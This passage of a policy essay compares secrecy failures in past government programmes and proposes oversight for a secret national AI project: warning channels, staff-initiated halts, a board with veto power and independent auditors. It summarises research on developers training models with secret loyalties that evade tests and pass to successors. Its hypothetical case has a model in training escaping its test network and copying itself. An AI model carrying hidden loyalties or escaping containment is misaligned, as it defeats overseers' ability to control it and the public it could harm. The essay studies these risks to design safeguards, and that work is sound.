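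Officials held 17 briefings on Stellar Wind for some members of Congress and their staff before *The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005. The agency's director said that nobody at the briefings had suggested stopping it. During the March 2004 dispute, the White House summoned eight congressional leaders but did not invite the Justice Department lawyers who doubted that the programme was legal. The White House counsel said afterwards that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue, but three of them said they had not.

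By 2007 court orders authorised the surveillance that the president had acknowledged. In 2008 Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than the president had claimed for that part of the programme. The scrutiny put the surveillance on a firmer legal basis but did not reduce it. The public saw a partly declassified version of the fuller Justice Department report only after *The New York Times* sued for it, according to the department's inspector general (DOJ OIG).

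### Open programmes overrun too

Secrecy does not explain every failure in these programmes. The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant physics machine that the Department of Energy began building in Texas, was public from the start, yet its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993, when Congress cancelled it. By then the government had spent some $2 billion on it. The secret A-12 had cost almost $2.7 billion when Cheney cancelled it, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991), so the collider's openness did not save much money by comparison.

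Openness did improve the debate over the collider. Auditors published their own estimates of its cost, and physicists in other fields argued that the money would do more good elsewhere. Members of Congress had these estimates and arguments available when they voted on the project, which they did several times. By contrast, the defense secretary who spoke to Congress about the A-12 did not know how bad its figures were.

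The C-17, another aircraft in Cheney's review, is an even closer comparison. It was a military transport with no special access restrictions, but McDonnell Douglas was building it under a similar fixed-price contract. In April 1990 Betti told Cheney that only the A-12 had a cost risk. By 1993 the Pentagon expected the C-17 to exceed its own ceiling by more than $1 billion. Fixed prices, optimistic contractors and officers who wanted their aircraft can evidently cause an overrun even when a programme isn't secret.

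| Programme | What restricted access caused or made worse | What open programmes also suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Congress could not ask whether to continue once Germany was out of the race | Costs far above the early estimates |
| Chevaline | Parliament learned of the overrun after the ministry had spent most of the money | Underestimated technical difficulty, and inflation |
| A-12 | Independent analysts could not see the figures for two years, and then lacked credibility | Optimistic contractors, and officers who held back bad news |
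| Timber Wind | Outside scientists could not question the rocket's safety or timetable | An unrealistic schedule |
| National Reconnaissance Office | Nobody added up the separate accounts | Agencies that hold on to money they do not need |
| Stellar Wind | No colleague could correct a flawed legal opinion | Lawyers who share their client's views |

Restricted access mostly affected how long a problem lasted and who could respond to it. The original mistakes were usually ordinary. The Navy's inquiry into the A-12 blamed an "abiding cultural problem" (quoted in a Los Angeles Times editorial, 1990), which an organisation can have whether or not its work is secret.

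The main exception is Stellar Wind, where secrecy may have helped cause the mistake as well as prolong it. Yoo might have written a more careful opinion if he had known that colleagues would read it.

### The defence that the bomb was finished

Supporters of secrecy can point out that the Manhattan Project worked. It tested a bomb less than three years after General Groves took charge, and the American public knew nothing about the bomb until August 1945. A debate in Congress in 1943 might have revealed the project to Germany and Japan. Members might also have cut the budget of a project that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and produced nothing they could see.

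This is a good defence of keeping the bomb from the public during a world war, but a weaker defence of keeping it from Truman's committee. The seven congressional leaders who heard about the project in 1944 did not reveal it, and telling a few more cleared legislators with technical advisers would have added little risk. Soviet intelligence already had sources inside the project. Many more people in Congress and industry knew about the B-29 bomber, which cost even more, and it still reached the battlefield.

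Finishing is also a limited test of success, because it shows that the scientists and engineers did their jobs but not that the government chose the right goal or paid a reasonable price. Chevaline also passed this test, since the submarines carried it until the 1990s.

### Six cases that somebody discovered

All six programmes became known because something went wrong, somebody talked, or a war ended. A secret programme that kept to its budget and obeyed the law would have given journalists and auditors much less to write about, and one that broke the law without being caught would not be on this list. So these cases cannot show how often secret programmes fail, or whether they fail more often than open ones.

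The F-117, the first American stealth fighter, was as secret as the A-12 and also used new technology, but it flew in 1981 and entered service without a comparable scandal. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) describes repeated complaints from Congress since the mid-1980s about the growing number of SAPs. An outsider would need records of all those programmes, and of similar open ones, to work out how much difference secrecy made, but the records are mostly secret.

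Single cases can still provide evidence about cause and effect. Between 25 and 28 March 1990, the Pentagon went from having no official estimate of a large overrun on the A-12 to having one of $1 billion, though almost nothing about the programme had changed except who could read its accounts. Yoo's opinion on Stellar Wind was likewise the same document before and after Goldsmith and Philbin read it. In both cases the evidence already existed, and competent people recognised the problem within days or months of seeing it.

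A newcomer to a secret AI programme might not find problems as quickly as Christle and Goldsmith did. Christle had used the same method on large contracts for years, and Goldsmith could compare Yoo's opinion with a published law, but inspectors have no equally settled method for judging a frontier model.

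## Safeguards proposed for a secret AI programme

Timber Wind became public because someone with access to it talked, and President Bush changed Stellar Wind when senior officials prepared to resign. These checks existed because both programmes needed people who might object. The leaders of a secret AI programme could use a system that does the work of thousands of people, leaving far fewer colleagues who could leak or resign.

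### When there is nobody left to refuse

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and several military commanders refused his orders. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Soldiers and officials can also obstruct an order without openly refusing it, by carrying it out slowly or demanding it in writing. An AI system trained only to follow instructions would not resist an order in any of these ways.

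Suppose each person who sees an unlawful order has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If the order takes 100 people to carry out, the chance that at least one of them reports it is over 99 per cent. If it takes five people and many AI agents, the chance is 23 per cent. A leader would probably choose those five for their loyalty, so the real chance could be much lower.

AI could also make a government easier to check. AI agents leave written records of their actions and often their reasoning, which other AI systems could search much faster than a human inspector could. Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI and send automatic alerts about suspicious behaviour to an outside body, such as a court or a congressional committee. An agent's records might then be better evidence than a frightened employee's testimony, but only if the leader can't edit the log or switch off the alerts.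 Companies that sell models to governments can't easily keep such a log, because their contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of an established democracy. The most visible way would be for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Each replacement might look like a reasonable way to save money or lives.

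Developers could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one of them. The model would behave normally in tests, and the armed forces might then use it to control drones or robots. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Third, leaders could keep the best model to themselves and, without changing its loyalties, use its skill at hacking, persuasion, weapons design or planning to increase their power. Secrecy makes this easier because nobody else knows what to prepare for.

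Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, audit them for secret loyalties, and share the most capable models with several independent groups. They want governments to forbid officials from using AI for partisan purposes, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and limit how many military systems one person can command. They also advise against merging a country's AI projects unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

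A single national project would struggle to follow some of these rules, because a government that has merged its leading developers has no independent supplier to buy from.

Safety research alone would not solve the problem. Forethought points out that a perfectly aligned model would still be catastrophic if it faithfully followed the instructions of someone planning a coup.

### Getting a warning out of a compartment

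Drawing partly on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised US project, but does not say whether the government should start one. Four of them would largely determine who hears about a danger and who can stop the work: rules for passing warnings upwards, procedures for pausing, a board with binding authority, and separate teams for audit and risk monitoring.

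The warnings would start with routine reports. Companies' policies in 2025 offered a guide to how often these should be made. OpenAI's called for tests each time "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. A 64-fold increase would therefore produce six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which the project must stop, so that leaders have time to respond.

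For discoveries too urgent for a routine report, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials at the same time. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979 any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could transmit it. An AI project would have to let contractors write messages too. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the NSA could run the new system, but the NSA might also want to use the model, so it should have no power to hold a message back.

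The board, the auditors, the risk monitors and named officials in the executive branch would receive the warnings. The programme should give these recipients access to every compartment beforehand, so that an auditor does not have to ask the director for permission to read a complaint about the director.

For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse points to a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews an employee's complaint. Someone else can speak for the employee, who stays anonymous and can appeal the result. This is better than a channel that only informs leaders of a disagreement, but anonymity is hard to preserve in a small compartment, where the details of a complaint may reveal who made it. A director could then punish the critic by withdrawing the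 access they need to do their job. The auditors would need the power to prevent this.

The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, says nobody has tested whether the law protects people who use these dissent channels. Contractors may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but a researcher might have only a strong suspicion that a model was hiding something. One proposal discussed by Hastings-Woodhouse would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Forethought also wants national security whistleblowers to be able to talk to Congress. This matters because the members of a dissent panel would probably work for the project.

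### Who can stop a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately if they suspect an extreme and imminent risk. The staff member would contact a duty officer, the only other person needed to carry out the halt. The duty officer would have no dealings with the model, in case it could persuade them not to stop the run. This safeguard would reveal unusually little secret information, because the duty officer needs to know which run to stop but not why.

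The person who ordered the halt might have an hour to justify it to the auditors and risk monitors, and several more hours to justify it to the board and a senior official. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a fault.

The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. The order would also have to go through the duty officer, because the project's computers would not be connected to any outside network.

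A spy could sabotage the project by using this power to stop runs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff might instead submit a request to stop a run, which auditors or risk monitors would have to review quickly. That would be safer against sabotage but too slow if a model could improve itself dramatically within hours, a possibility she considers speculative but hard to rule out. Mistaken halts might not waste much time. If each of 150 people wrongly stopped a run once every two years, for an hour each time, the project would lose 75 hours a year, less than 1 per cent of its time, plus the time needed to restart.

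The project would also stop at planned checkpoints before training, after the first main stage of training, before staff started using the model, and before the model gained access to more data, computers or other systems. At each checkpoint, the project could continue only if the technical team gave the board a safety case showing that it was safe enough to do so.

### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create the board and give it legal power to forbid a large training run or a risky use of a model inside the project. Its members would be civilian technical experts, appointed in the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The nuclear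 safety board can only make recommendations, which the department must answer but can reject. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer model for the binding powers she proposes.

Members of the AI board would need access to every compartment, and the same access to data centres and staff that on-site contractors have. They would also need their own technical staff, since five people could not check the evidence in a long safety case.

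Suitable board members might be hard to find. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would recruit from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Their staff know the subject well, but many know one another and worry about similar things, so they might share some blind spots. Opponents would also accuse such a board of having wanted from the start to stop the project.

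Approval at a checkpoint would need a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse does not give a number, but on a board of five it would presumably be four, so any two members could stop the work. If at most three members could come from the president's party, approval would need at least one vote from outside that party.

Much would depend on how the law treated empty seats. If it counted only the members present, a president could leave two seats unfilled and win approval with the other three votes. If it always required four votes, two empty seats would stop the project, so the president would have good reason to fill them. But senators who opposed the project could then stop it by refusing to confirm anyone.

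Hastings-Woodhouse would restrict the board as far as possible to technical safety. It could decide that a model was too dangerous to use, but not what the government should do with a safe one. This keeps the board from becoming too powerful, but a model that reliably obeyed the president could pass every safety test and then help the president spy on political opponents. She says the danger of concentrating power deserves serious consideration but does not try to solve it. Somebody would have to approve the rules on whom the model obeys and check the logs for unlawful uses. If the board didn't, Congress would need to give the job to another body with the same access.

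### Auditors and risk monitors

The auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and several steps ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep both teams separate from the people who manage the risks, because anyone who wants the project to continue has a reason to underestimate its dangers. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also wanted a clear distinction between assessing and managing risk. But it did not recommend separate staff for the two jobs, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks weekly meetings could prevent that.

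Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe accurately, and experts' figures differ enormously. A report of a 3 per cent risk might make the project's leaders overconfident. Comparing estimates could still be useful, because a jump from 1 to 3 per cent between two checkpoints would prompt the board to ask what had changed.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the audit, like the one Congress created to oversee reconstruction spending in Afghanistan. The Department of Defense's own inspector general and the GAO could also examine the project, but she doubts they have enough technical expertise. A special inspector general would need access to all compartments and a legal right to demand records. The risk monitors would need every test result, and the only special power they would need is to send their estimates to the board without the director's approval.

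The other three features support these four. A geopolitics division would track rivals' progress and plan for crises. It would be independent of the developers, so they could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. One of its plans would deal with an attempted coup by people in the project. However, the division might sit in the Department of Defense, and it could then do little if the defense secretary were involved. A verification project would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. A plan for automated research would limit how much AI could speed up the work, since research that moved 30 times faster might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

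### One dangerous finding under two sets of rules

A hypothetical secret programme has 150 staff. The director and 11 assistants know everything, and the other 138 work in six compartments of 23, which handle data, training, evaluation, research on controlling the model, security and operations. The evaluation team discovers that a model still in training can break out of a closed test network and copy itself to other computers. The director has intelligence that a rival is only a few months behind and wants to finish the training run.

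Suppose first that the programme is a waived special access programme (SAP) at the Pentagon, so only the leaders of the defence committees receive briefings. The head of evaluation tells the director about a new capability. Now 35 people know about it and 115 do not, including the 23 running the training. The director might tell the deputy secretary of defense, but Section 119 does not require anyone to notify Congress of a new capability.

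Up to 12 legislators and their staff directors may hear about it at the next briefing, perhaps months later. They will probably hear it from the director, who could describe it as a security problem that the programme is studying. They can't ask an outside expert whether this description is fair. If they are still worried, they can try to cut the next budget, but by then the training may be over. An evaluator could complain to the inspector general, who could investigate, but only the director and the director's superiors could stop the run.

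If the same programme had a board, the run would stop within minutes of an evaluator contacting the duty officer. An emergency message would go to perhaps 20 more people: five board members, eight auditors, six risk monitors and a White House official. The training team would also have to learn what happened, because it must help write a safety case before the run can restart.

The director tells the board that a rival is close behind. The technical team offers to isolate the computers more thoroughly, and three board members think this is enough. Two disagree because the testers never expected the model to escape from the first network. Three votes are too few to resume the run, so it stays paused. The director can present better evidence later but can't overrule the board.

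Even so, most of Congress might not hear about the dispute for months, because Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would not send the warnings to legislators and inspectors general normally report to Congress only twice a year. Congress could require the board to tell the full defence committees within a week about any pause lasting more than a day. It could also require immediate notice if the president ordered the project to ignore a veto, since the president could otherwise keep the order secret by classifying it.

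### What to publish and what to keep secret

A government could publish anything that does not need protection, so that fewer people need access to secret information. It could divide the remaining information between cleared overseers and the people working in each compartment.

| Who can see it | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The programme's existence, total budget and legal basis; the rules its models follow; the board members' names and financial interests; the number of pauses and vetoes each year |
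| Cleared overseers and their technical staff | Test results, safety cases, a list of compartments and what each one costs, accidents, and logs of how officials use the model |
| People working in the compartment | Model weights, training methods and the targets of operations |

Auditors would still need the right to enter any compartment and inspect its contents, though not to remove them. Otherwise officials could hide misconduct by moving the evidence into the most secret tier.

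Publishing a secret AI programme's total budget has a good precedent. Since 2007 the US government has published the total for its national intelligence programme without saying how much each agency gets.

Publishing the model's rules carries more risk, but OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on how their models should behave. A secret programme could publish the rules on whom its models obey and what they refuse, while keeping its methods of detecting attacks secret. It might also want a secret annex for military operations, which could secretly override the public rules. Cleared overseers would therefore have to confirm that the annex was consistent with those rules. The programme could also publish a hash of the annex, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Investigators could then check years later whether officials had shown overseers the real version.

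The programme should have to give the board written reasons for restricting any item further, and each restriction should end after a year unless the board renews it. Timber Wind's managers could not produce written reasons of this kind.

### Delay and leaks

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that her rules would delay AGI. She thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025, when she made the proposal. A board that applied her standard strictly would have to stop the project until scientists learned how to write one. Better administration would not shorten the delay, so the board would face constant pressure to lower its standard.

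Anyone who thinks a rival is about to build AGI will find such a delay unacceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that if the danger is real, the United States should tell China that it has paused, offer evidence of the danger and try to negotiate a treaty. She also warns that the rival may not be as close as it seems. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that mistaken intelligence about Germany and the Soviet Union had made them less careful. The board would probably need to see the intelligence for itself, because the director would use it to argue for continuing. That would draw the board into the strategic questions she wants it to avoid, though she accepts that no clear line separates those questions from safety.

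Giving 20 overseers full access would increase the risk of leaks. At the same illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent per person a year, the 12 people in the example who know everything have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one leak between them in a year. Adding the overseers raises this to about 3 per cent. A foreign intelligence service would also have more people to target. A disloyal overseer without a copy of the weights, though, could describe the model but not hand it over.

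### Capturing or defying the board

Members of the board might come to identify with the project, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did with nuclear power. Single fixed terms and a ban on working for the project's contractors afterwards would help prevent this. Politicians could also change the board's purpose or withhold its funding. *AI Governance* (2026) notes that the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it. The paper proposes a research institute outside government, far from any political capital, with an endowment that the donor could not take back. Such an institute would be much harder to capture than a federal board, but it would study how institutions behave, not what particular models can do. It would have no right to see secrets, though it could usefully criticise whatever the programme published.

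A president might dismiss board members over their votes. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose powers are the closest model for the board's. Congress could allow removal only for misconduct, but a president could challenge that restriction in court and continue the project in the meantime.

The current administration seems unlikely to ask for such a board. The Super Intelligence Force is due to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, but its charter calls for ways to strengthen the government's response to incidents under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. A board with binding powers would need a new law. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", an argument a president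 could use to reject a veto.

Congress could make a veto harder to ignore by forbidding the project to spend money on a training run the board had rejected. Federal officials who knowingly spend money without legal authority can face prosecution, though this almost never happens. An official asked to approve the payment would at least have a strong reason to refuse.

Controls built into the computer chips might provide a stronger barrier. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that would run only with a valid licence. RAND thinks this technology is possible but may take several years to develop. She wants it for enforcing international agreements, but a board could also use it to withhold permission for a training run. A president could order engineers to remove the restriction, but that would take time and require people who understood the chips, one of whom might refuse or tell Congress.
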